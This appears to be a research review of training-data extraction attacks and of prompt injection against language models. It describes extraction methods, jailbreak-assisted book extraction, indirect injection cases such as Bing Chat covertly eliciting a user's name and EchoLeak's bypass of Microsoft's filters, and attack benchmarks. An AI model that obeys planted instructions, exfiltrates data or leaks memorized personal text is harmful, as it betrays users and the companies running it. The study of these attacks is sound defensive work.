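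Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-authorship steps separate one researcher from another. Within five steps, 17% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with about 22% when the labels were shuffled at random. By this measure, the gap is real but modest. About half of the researchers in the network had also published work with keywords from both fields, which makes the division look less complete than it does from the 83% figure alone.

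The 6,442-paper study did not compare safety with security, although some have taken it as evidence about AI research communities in general. Its safety keywords include "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection", while "data privacy" is on its ethics list. One of its twelve conferences specialises in secure and trustworthy machine learning, and the study included 112 of that conference's 130 papers. The study therefore counts many people who would call themselves security researchers as safety researchers. If they had no contact with other safety researchers, the 83% figure would not show it. The language model was also told to reject papers about protecting systems from traditional cyberattacks, which excluded other security specialists.

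No published study appears to have directly measured collaboration between AI safety and AI security researchers. Li and colleagues' comparison of titles was not limited to AI and stopped in 2019. ETO groups papers partly by whether they cite one another, so its group labeled "Security and Safety of Language Models" is weak evidence of closer contact in recent years. But people can cite work by researchers they have never met, and the label doesn't show who wrote the papers.

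Roytburg and Miller's method would work for this question with different inputs. A researcher would have to add the main security conferences, which are not among their twelve, and label authors by where they trained or published before working on language models. Labelling authors by keyword would not separate the two communities, since both now write about jailbreaks.

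## Training data extraction: what was shown and why it was doubted

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gave developers a way to measure how strongly a language model has memorized a particular secret. The researchers were concerned about programs that complete people's sentences after training on other people's email. If one person had written their social security number in a message, a stranger who typed the same opening words might get the number as a suggestion.

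### A planted number

The researchers added an invented secret, "The random number is 281265017", to about five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. Nine random digits don't help a model predict the news, so any trace of them in the trained model is unintended memorization. The researchers then ranked all one billion nine-digit versions of the sentence by how likely each was under the model.

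They called the result the secret's exposure. Write $|R|$ for the number of possible secrets and "rank" for the true secret's place in the list:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 (\text{rank})$$

The planted number came first, so its exposure was

$$\log_2 (10^9) - \log_2 (1) \approx 29.9 - 0 \approx 30 \text{ bits}$$

This is the highest possible value for nine digits. Someone without the model would need about 500 million guesses on average to find the number, while someone with the model could get it on the first guess. If the number had ranked thousandth, its exposure would have been about 20 bits, and an attacker working down the list would have needed a thousand guesses. If the model had learned nothing about the number, the number's exposure would typically have been about 1 bit.

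A search found the number after about 100,000 queries by following the most probable digits first, so an attacker does not have to score all billion candidates.

The researchers also tested the search on real secrets by training models on emails from the energy company Enron, which a US regulator had released during an investigation. The emails contained ten credit card and social security numbers, and the search recovered three of them within hours. But the task would be much harder for an outsider, because the researchers had the models on their own computers and knew what format to look for.

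Google applied the test to Smart Compose, a Gmail feature trained on millions of users' emails. Even a phrase planted 10,000 times among roughly a billion sequences reached an exposure of only 10, too low for the search to recover it. In a smaller model, the researchers almost eliminated exposure with differential privacy, a training method that adds noise so that no single example can change the model much. This method made training take 10 to 100 times as long and made the model's predictions worse.

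The measure is still in use. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict where people will travel.

### Why a small average gap proved little

Many researchers thought large language models were unlikely to leak training text because they did not overfit. A model overfits when its loss is much lower on its training text than on new text. Developers often trained the largest models on enormous collections of text, sometimes passing through them only once, and found almost no difference between the two losses. In 2020, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the US patent office that copying from any given work was likely to be "at most, *de minimis*", or too slight to matter. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) quotes this comment.

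The belief was half right. Overfitting does lead to leaks, but the absence of overfitting does not rule them out, because the gap between the losses is an average. Suppose a model's loss on new passages averages $\ell$. It has learned a share $q$ of its training passages by heart, so its loss on those is zero, and it does no better on the rest than on new text. Then

$$L_{\text{train}} = (1-q)\,\ell + q \times 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{test}} - L_{\text{train}} = q\,\ell$$

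If a model has memorized one passage in a thousand, its training loss is 0.1% lower than its test loss, which no developer would call overfitting. But if the training set has 100 million passages, the model can recite 100,000 of them. The gap for OpenAI's GPT-2, which Carlini and colleagues later attacked, was about 10%, and even that did not count as significant overfitting.

This reasoning mistakenly used an average-case measure to answer a worst-case question. *The Secret Sharer* already contained evidence against it. When Carlini and colleagues deliberately trained a small model for too long, exposure peaked when the model did best on new text and did not rise further once overfitting began. Two standard remedies for overfitting had no noticeable effect on exposure. But the models were small and most of the secrets were planted, so it was still reasonable to doubt that someone could extract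 real text from a large model without knowing what to look for.

### Generate, rank, check

The GPT-2 study, posted in December 2020 and published in 2021, tested that. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web text that it never released. The attack had three steps.

The researchers first generated 600,000 passages. A third came from an empty prompt, a third had extra randomness in the opening words, and a third continued a few words from web pages.

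They then ranked the passages by signs of memorization. The simplest sign is low perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a passage of $n$ tokens it is

$$\mathcal{P} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave each token after seeing the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2; if every token had a probability of one in a hundred, it is 100. Memorized text tends to score low, but so does a passage that says "I love you" fifty times.

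To remove such passages, the researchers compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of how predictable the text was. One version used zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive text compresses well, so low perplexity on it is weak evidence of memorization. A long random identifier barely compresses, so if GPT-2's perplexity on it is still low, the identifier was probably in the training text.

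The researchers searched the web for 1,800 of the passages that seemed most likely to be memorized, and OpenAI compared them with the original training data. Together, they confirmed that the model had memorized 604 of them. With the best combination of generating and ranking methods, 67 out of 100 candidates were memorized.

Most of the recovered text was dull material such as news headlines, software licences and error logs. But 46 non-news passages named individuals, and 16 contained private individuals' contact details. One string of 87 random characters came from a single document, where it appeared ten times.

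The extraction disproved the claim that a model without significant overfitting doesn't memorize. It is weaker evidence of how much GPT-2 had memorized, because the 604 passages are only 0.1% of what the model generated and the researchers inspected very little of the rest. The attack also could not be aimed at a chosen person, since it recovered whatever the model happened to produce.

### Size, repetition and longer prompts

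Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, got a much better estimate by using models whose training text was public. They gave a model the beginning of a training passage and counted the passage as memorized if the model's continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. A version of this test with a 50-token prompt is still common, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

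Memorization increased with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appeared in the training text, and the length of the prompt. In a sample chosen to include many repeated passages, a tenfold increase in model size raised the memorized share by 19 percentage points. The largest model, with 6 billion weights, completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after 450 tokens. Overall, it had memorized at least 1% of its training data.

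Some passages are so predictable that any good model could complete them. To account for this, the researchers gave the same prompts to a GPT-2 model trained on different text. It completed about 6% of the passages, while a model of similar size that had trained on them completed 40%, so most of that model's matches came from memorization rather than guessing.

A more serious objection is that the test supplies the true beginning of each passage, which an attacker usually doesn't have. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters. They prompted the same 6-billion-parameter model with random scraps of Wikipedia and recovered about 35% of the passages that the test had identified as memorized, along with some it had missed. An attacker without the training data would therefore get less than the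 test suggests, but still a great deal.

### What chat training hid

At first, ChatGPT seemed to be an exception. When Nasr and colleagues gave short random prompts to the model behind it, only 0.02% of its output belonged to copied passages of at least 50 tokens, compared with 0.85% for a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation.

Chat training makes extraction harder in two ways. A chatbot replies to the user's text instead of continuing it, so the usual extraction prompts stop working. Developers also train chatbots to decline some requests for training text. Neither change removes the memorized passages from the weights.

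The researchers then found a repetitive prompt that made the model produce text resembling ordinary web pages instead of conversational replies. They spent $200 in fees and recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They confirmed these by finding exact matches in nine terabytes of web text. Of 15,000 sampled outputs, 16.9% contained memorized personal information such as email addresses and telephone numbers.

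The researchers also used the recovered passages to check whether an ordinary test would have detected the memorization. They gave each model the 1,000 longest passages without the last 50 tokens and asked it to complete them. The chat model completed 3.5% correctly and the sister model 75%. A company that tested only the chat model this way would have concluded that it had memorized almost nothing.

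Nasr and colleagues estimated that the attack might recover about a gigabyte of text with a larger budget. This estimate is very rough because it assumes ChatGPT would behave like a smaller public model under heavy querying. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. The attack remains important because it showed that training a model to converse can hide memorization from the people responsible for checking it.

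### From passages to whole books

These studies mostly recovered fragments. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) asked how much of a particular book a particular model contains, testing 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download.

For each stretch of 100 tokens in a book, they gave the model the first 50 and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly:

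$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

Even if the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, the product over 50 tokens is only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a stretch as extracted if $p_z$ was at least 0.1%.

To check that this threshold did not pick up lucky guesses, they ran the same test on books published after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no stretch had a probability above one in a quadrillion. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) criticises some earlier studies for overstating extraction, for example by counting passages too short to distinguish memorization from predictable writing. It calls for this kind of comparison.

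Most models had not memorized most books, but the averages were misleading. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of the passages in the collection the books came from, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. It could also reproduce almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the first few words. The copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because outsiders cannot see the probabilities they assign to words, and companies add safeguards against copying. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots the opening words of a book, asked them to continue it, and kept asking for more. When a model refused, they used an automated jailbreak that tried altered versions of the request until one worked. They counted only passages of at least 100 words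 that matched the book almost exactly. The table gives their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The figures come from single runs with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the models. They are also extreme cases. The researchers tried thirteen books, most of which they chose because Llama had memorized them heavily, and most runs on the copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. All four models are now old. Still, the results show that memorized text had survived both chat training and the companies' filters, and that two of the models would reproduce a famous book without a jailbreak.

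### Whether the low priority was reasonable

In 2021, there were good reasons not to worry much about extraction. GPT-2's training text came from the public web, so anyone could find nearly all the recovered passages with a search engine. Carlini and colleagues had chosen GPT-2 partly for that reason, to avoid exposing anything still private. An attacker could not easily choose a victim, and most training text was never extracted. Cooper and colleagues point out that even for books, there are easier methods of piracy.

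Smart Compose also supports this defence. Google trained the product on private mail and tested it for memorization, so at least in that case the precautions matched the sensitivity of the data.

But public text can still do harm when it is repeated out of context. In the GPT-2 study, Carlini and colleagues recovered a person's name, address and telephone number, which had been posted online as contact details for a software project. A chatbot might give the same details to a stranger who had asked about something else. The model also reproduced text that was no longer on its original web pages, so deleting a page does not remove its text from a model that has memorized it.

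The defence is also stronger in hindsight than it was at the time. Someone who knew that models memorize text could reasonably have decided that leaks of public text mattered less than other problems. But people who thought memorization required overfitting had not made that judgement. They did not think there was much to leak, so they would have been just as unconcerned about a model trained on medical records.

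None of these studies documents a criminal stealing private data by extraction, so the low priority given to extraction as a threat to ordinary users has held up fairly well. But that low priority was a poor reason to skip the tests before training on sensitive text.

### Private data and copyright claims

The argument that the text is public anyway fails when a company fine-tunes a model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised collection of text. If the maker of the email assistant fine-tunes it on a client's old correspondence, anyone who can query the assistant might recover parts of those messages from its weights. Cutting off the assistant's access to the inbox limits what a hijacked agent can steal, but it would not prevent this kind of recovery.

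In 2020, Carlini and colleagues thought fine-tuning might make a model forget some of its earlier training text, but might also add new leaks. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) tests for such leaks by planting secret codes in fine-tuning data and comparing the probability of the true code with those of alternatives. This comparison can reveal slight memorization even when the model never produces the code in its answers. A company that asks its assistant for secrets and gets none therefore has only weak evidence that the secrets are safe.

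Copyright has also made the extraction of public text matter more. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, report more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. One question is whether a model that has memorized a book is itself a copy of it. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that it is. They say a model has memorized a work if someone can reconstruct a nearly exact copy of a substantial part of the work from the model. On this view, memorization happens during training, so users who set out to extract the text do not cause it.

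Courts have disagreed about how copyright applies to language models. As Ahmed and colleagues summarise the cases, a German court found that both the text memorized inside a model and the text it produces can infringe copyright. That ruling was under appeal when they wrote in January 2026. Two American courts found that training can be fair use, a defence that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Both noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Extraction studies could supply that evidence in later cases, but only for works that a model has memorized.

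Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Both call this outcome unsatisfying as policy, though Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits. In the litigation against OpenAI, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) similarly argues that judges should consider a model's outputs "under realistic conditions" when deciding whether its use of the works was transformative, a central issue in fair use. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which supports the plaintiffs, replies in its own brief that AI training serves no transformative purpose.

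If courts adopt a test based on ease of extraction, they will judge the same evidence differently from security researchers. A security team must assume that somebody will make 5,179 attempts if the secret is valuable enough. A judge may decide that a user who tries that many times is responsible for the copy, and give more weight to evidence that a model recites a book on request.

The differences between books also matter in court. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but less than 1% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions, in which many authors sue together over a shared injury, are a poor fit for claims about memorization. To show that a model contains a particular book, an author will probably have to test the model on it.

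## Prompt injection: what was shown and why it was set aside

In training data extraction, the attacker gets text out of a model. In prompt injection, the attacker puts text in.

### Several authors, one prompt

Write $s$ for the developer's instructions to the email assistant, $u$ for the user's request and $d$ for the incoming message. The model computes

$$P(\text{next token} \mid s \,\Vert\, u \,\Vert\, d)$$

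where $\Vert$ means "followed by". In words: the probability of every possible next token depends on the whole of the joined text, including the part a stranger wrote. Developers can put labels around each part and train the model to give their own part more weight. This changes the probabilities, often by a lot, but nothing in the calculation prevents $d$ from having the larger effect.

In databases, a barrier of this kind stops SQL injection. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name, and its programmer builds each query by pasting whatever the visitor types into a line of SQL, the language in which programs query databases. A visitor can type a name followed by a command to delete the customer table, and the database will carry out both. The cure is a parameterised query, which sends the database a command $q$ with a gap in it and, separately, the visitor's text $v$:

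$$\text{result} = \mathrm{run}(\mathrm{parse}(q),\, v)$$

The database works out what to do from $q$ alone. The visitor still decides which name it searches for, but cannot add a command.

Prompt injection starts from the same mistake as SQL injection. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. The software pastes each CV below the recruiter's instructions, and one applicant hides an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview. The remedy for SQL injection does not work here, because a language model has no parsing step that could set its task before it processes the CV. Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, quotes a programmer known as Glyph, who explains that SQL injection exploits a mistake in syntax, which a programmer can correct, but a prompt in ordinary English has no formal syntax to get wrong.

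Another difference would remain even if someone found a way to label text reliably. An email assistant has to act on some requests in emails, whereas a database never has to act on a request in a customer's name. A client who asks for last month's figures is making a legitimate request, and the user may well want the assistant to send them. So the assistant can't ignore every instruction in $d$. It has to determine which ones the user would approve of, and an attacker can word a message to look like one of those.

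David C thinks a better comparison is the "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its access for someone who has less. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check the requester's permissions, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". They may therefore be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The National Cyber Security Centre had earlier used the SQL comparison as a warning, which ThreatDown, a security company's news site, reported under the headline *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. David C now calls the comparison dangerous, because people who know how to fix SQL injection may expect the same kind of fix. But he still draws on the history of SQL injection. Programmers first described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core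 part of many websites and few sites had protected them. It took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults. He fears a similar wave of attacks as companies add language models to most of their software. His forecast rests on one precedent, though companies are already deploying language models widely before protecting them.

### From a private report to a public name

Jon Cefalu, a researcher at Preamble, says he discovered the flaw on 3 May 2022 and told OpenAI the same day. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) reproduces the email, which concerned GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and its use for classifying text. According to Preamble, OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and the company sent more examples the next day. Preamble then kept the report private until late September.

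Preamble sells AI security products and gains from having been first, so its account needs checking. Part of it has independent support. *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on the problem, was posted on 5 September 2022, a week before the attack was named. Cefalu also gave the May date publicly on 23 September, in a reader's comment on the blog Schneier on Security (2022), so the company did not invent the date years later. However, the evidence for what happened in May is Preamble's own copy of its correspondence, on a page it has revised since (it links to a guide from December 2022), and the emails don't rule out that someone else noticed the flaw earlier.

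Riley Goodside, a data scientist, demonstrated the attack publicly. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence from English into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to disregard the request and print a taunt instead, which the model did. The attack still worked after he added a warning that the text might contain tricks and ordered the model not to fall for them. On 12 September, a day after Goodside's posts, the software developer Simon Willison described them on his blog and proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection.

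In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped that the solution would resemble a parameterised query, with one field for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that it was vulnerable to prompt injection despite them. In April 2023 Willison added a note to the post saying that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with current language models.

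Security specialists recognised the principle at once. Readers of Schneier on Security compared the attack to macros, the small programs that can hide in Word documents, and to the old problem of computers storing programs and data in the same memory. But one of those readers quoted Bruce Schneier, who has written about computer security for decades, as saying it was an attack he "had not previously considered".

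Remoteli.io, a website that lists remote jobs, ran a GPT-3 bot on Twitter that sent cheerful replies to posts about remote work. On 15 September, within three days of prompt injection being named, people discovered that they could add instructions to their posts. They got the bot to threaten the president, accuse a senator of being the Zodiac Killer and reveal the instructions its owner had given it. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) reported that hundreds of people joined in and the bot shut down. The article also credited Preamble with publishing before Goodside.

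Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, tested the trick experimentally. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications, added hostile user input to each, and counted how often the model abandoned its task. They distinguished goal hijacking, which makes the model print text of the attacker's choice, from prompt leaking, which makes it reveal the developer's instructions. Their best attacks succeeded in 58.6% of cases for goal hijacking and 23.6% for prompt leaking. The attacks were short handwritten phrases that needed no technical skill.

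In all of these cases the attacker typed directly into the application. The worst result was an offensive post or a leaked prompt, which harmed the application's owners.

### When the attacker is somebody else

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the injected instructions arrive in a web page or an email. Until then, according to the paper, people had mostly attacked their own sessions.

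The researchers built a mock chat application on OpenAI's models and gave it tools for searching the web, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and saving notes. In one test, an incoming email caused the assistant to forward the message to everyone in the address book, so that it could spread to other people's assistants like a computer worm. In another, the model saved part of the planted text in its notes. After the researchers reset the session, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation, which restarted the attack.

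The researchers also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser. They hid instructions in pages on their own computers, to avoid exposing the public, and asked the chatbot about those pages. One page instructed it to find out the user's name without arousing suspicion. When a researcher playing a journalist asked about the weather, the chatbot followed up with friendly questions about work and, once it had a name, offered a link with the name encoded in it, though the instructions had suggested none of these tactics.

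Bing Chat also ended the conversation when a user typed certain known jailbreaks, but the same text worked when it was in a web page. Microsoft had been checking what users typed but not the other text the model read.

This was good evidence that the attack was possible, but it gave little indication of how often it would work, because the mock tools returned prepared content and Greshake and colleagues showed examples without giving success rates. They also found that instructions hidden in a software package could influence GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, but the effect weakened in larger projects because Copilot chose its context from many files.

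Over the next two years companies connected models to much more data and many more tools. Willison later coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The Twitter bot had no private data beyond its own instructions, but an assistant that reads a company's mail can have all three. Checking for this combination is useful to designers, but avoiding it does not guarantee security. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, said in June 2026 that attacks had already worked with only two of the three (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

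### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails, files and chats. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that a stranger could use Copilot to steal a company's data by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's published account.

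The attacker needed an employee's email address but no access to the company's systems. Nothing happened when the email arrived. Later, when the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot's software searched for relevant material and might pick up the attacker's email along with internal documents, all of which went into one prompt. Instructions in the email then led Copilot to put the most sensitive details from that prompt into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's program tried to display the image, it sent that address, including the data, to the attacker's server. The attacker had also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

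Microsoft had expected attacks of this kind and had put several obstacles in the way.

| Safeguard | What it was for | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that screened incoming text | Detecting instructions aimed at the AI | The email read like a business request to its human recipient |
| A filter on Copilot's answers | Removing links to outside websites | The filter missed links in a less common format |
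| A list of approved web addresses | Preventing the program from loading images from anywhere else | One approved Microsoft service would fetch outside content on request |

People often describe EchoLeak as a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. But the employee did have to ask Copilot a question, and Copilot's search had to select the attacker's email. The attacker therefore couldn't choose when the attack happened or ask for a particular document, and could get only what Copilot had gathered for that question.

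Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025. Both published the details on 11 June. Microsoft said that customers did not need to do anything and that it had no evidence anyone had exploited the flaw.

Aim's EchoLeak attack took data from a widely used business product that already had a filter for injections. This removed one common reason for doubt, since Greshake and colleagues had shown data theft with mock tools and a cooperative user. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from a production system, but that is too strong, because its discoverers reported the flaw and Microsoft repaired it before anyone else is known to have used it. Cato AI Labs found three more ways to extract data from the same product in 2026, so the repair seems to have closed one route and left the underlying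 weakness in place.

### Demonstrations, attempts and crimes

Demonstrations had become routine by 2026. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four from separate research teams within about ten days in July. But such lists can mix different problems. In one of the four, a malicious browser extension forged a mouse click to make Anthropic's browser assistant read the user's mail. The assistant's extension failed to check that the click was real, which is an ordinary software flaw that a programmer can fix by adding the check.

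Evidence of real attackers is harder to interpret. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of the public web for planted instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month, for known injection patterns. They then used the Gemini model and human reviewers to remove the many false alarms, which arose because articles that explain prompt injection contain examples of it.

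Most of what remained was not criminal. SecurityWeek lists pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, helpful guidance for them, and text meant to improve a site's standing in AI search results, along with some malicious attacks. A few pages contained commands to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to succeed because they were too simple. According to a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, most authors seemed to be individuals running experiments or pranks.

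Google's search would have missed many attacks, because it left out social media and looked only for known patterns, which doesn't find new wording. It also could not cover email, the most direct route for an attack on the owner of the email assistant. The result is therefore better evidence about the open web than about attacks in general.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), an academic study, found planted instructions on thousands of web pages and concluded that most came from a fairly small set of templates. It interprets this as a sign that injection is becoming a reusable practice. That is possible, since criminals do share tools, but jokes and anti-AI notices also spread by copying, so reuse doesn't show why people planted the instructions.

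Some attempts are clearly criminal. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents pay in cryptocurrency. A month later, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Together with the phishing emails Barracuda reported, this is good evidence that criminals are attempting prompt injection. None of these reports establishes that an agent paid anyone or that a victim lost data.

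The clearest confirmed use of prompt injection in 2026 was by Alibaba Cloud. In December a Chinese developer reported that the company's official command-line tool had started to return errors with a long block of English text in which his AI agent was asked for his login name, email and internet address, and for its own instructions and tools. His requests required none of this information. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the company said this was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests. But the developer found that a single request carrying the tool's exact identifier could bring the text back, though another user could not reproduce the effect.

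Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending such prompts, and there is no evidence that any agent handed over the data. The case is still a problem for defences that trust known sources. The text came from the genuine service over a properly certified connection, but trusting a company to run one's servers does not give it permission to question one's agent.

### What a detection figure measures

Security companies publish more dramatic numbers. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) repeats a claim that detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of all observed prompts. It attributes the claim to a July report by Check Point, which sells security products. The figure covers only the prompts that Check Point could observe, and the company's customers may not be typical of language model users.

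A detection is also only an alarm. Write $\pi$ for the true share of prompts that contain an injection, $t$ for the share of injections the detector catches, and $f$ for the share of harmless prompts it flags by mistake. Then the share of prompts it flags is

$$\pi t + (1-\pi) f$$

If $f$ were 1%, the detector would flag 1% of prompts even if there were no attacks. Google's trouble with false alarms shows that this is a practical concern.

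False alarms at a constant rate can't explain the increase, though. If the flagged share really rose from about 0.2% to 1%, then $f$ was no higher than about 0.2% in March, and at least 0.8 percentage points of the May figure came from something new. The cause might have been more attacks, a more sensitive detector, or more agents that browse the web and come across pranks and articles about injection. The figure also doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded, since the detector may have blocked the text or the model may have ignored it.

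### Why so few people followed it up

Some people took prompt injection seriously early on. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software risks, put it first in its 2023 list for language-model applications. Perez and Ribeiro's paper on it won a best-paper award at a 2022 workshop on machine learning safety, which suggests that the safety community saw the subject as part of its field. Prompt injection was neglected relative to jailbreaks, which Iyer and colleagues found in far more papers.

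The best reason for the slow start is that there was little to steal. In September 2022 Willison told Ars Technica that if only the person using a tool saw its output, an injection "likely doesn't matter". He was right about most GPT-3 applications of the time. Greshake and colleagues had to build their mock assistant before products like it existed, and they thought of it then as a guess about the future. But Bing Chat was reading web pages by early 2023, and Microsoft announced its office Copilot within months of ChatGPT's release. A lack of targets can't explain why injection remained so far behind after that.

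Preamble's decision to keep its report private explains even less. Outsiders did not learn of the attack for about four months, from 3 May until the paper of 5 September. Private reporting is normal practice because it gives a company time to repair a flaw before attackers learn of it. In this case no repair was coming, and GPT-3 was still vulnerable when Goodside tried the attack. An earlier announcement might have started the discussion sooner, but it would not have changed how researchers responded once they had all heard about the attack.

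The first famous case, a Twitter bot, was also funny. Gizmodo described researchers and developers as "equal parts bemused and concerned" by it, and Ars Technica suggested that injection might mostly make companies look foolish. Willison wrote that his amusement was turning into concern. The jokes made the attack famous within days. They may also have made it look trivial, but nobody seems to have measured this. Jailbreaks were at least as entertaining, yet they attracted far more research.

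Confusion between prompt injection and jailbreaking probably did more damage. Even careful writers draw the line in different places. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, says that a jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless, while an injection makes user input look like a system instruction. By that definition, the user could be the attacker in both cases. Reddy and Gujral include a well-known role-playing jailbreak of ChatGPT among their examples of prompt injection. Anyone who thinks of injection as a kind of jailbreak will expect training a model to refuse harmful requests to address both. But a request to forward an email isn't harmful in itself, so this training doesn't teach the model to refuse it.

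There is little evidence that many researchers expected better models to solve prompt injection by following their developers' instructions more faithfully. Willison's early hope was instead for a separation of inputs. The first measurements suggested that better models could be more vulnerable. Perez and Ribeiro's attack succeeded 13.8% of the time against the smallest version of GPT-3 and 58.6% of the time against the newest, probably because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following an attacker's. By April 2026, Google no longer talked about a cure. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote that this is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

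The difficulty of testing indirect prompt injection may have mattered as much as any of these reasons. Anyone can try a jailbreak by typing into a chat window and reading the reply. To study indirect injection, Greshake and colleagues had to build an application with an inbox, an address book and a memory, plant a message in it, and check what the assistant did. Until ready-made test environments such as InjecAgent and AgentDojo appeared in 2024, every research group that wanted to measure the attack had to do much of this work itself.

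## Whether better models become secure models

In 2022 Perez and Ribeiro found that the newest version of GPT-3 was easier to hijack than the smallest one. Many models released in 2026 resist planted instructions better than their predecessors. If models become resistant simply by becoming more capable, or by being trained to do what their users want, then security needs no separate effort and a company can wait for the next release. Waiting is a poor plan if the resistance comes from work aimed at stopping attackers, or if it disappears when attackers change their methods.

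### Success rates in recent models

With each major model, developers publish a system card, which reports how they tested the model before release. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, includes results from a benchmark that the AI security company Gray Swan built with model developers and the British and American government institutes. Gray Swan collected attacks from public competitions it had run, in which people tried to hijack AI agents. It removed duplicates, kept 1,804 attacks that worked well across different models, and used them in 37 scenarios. The attacks are designed to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money.

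The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

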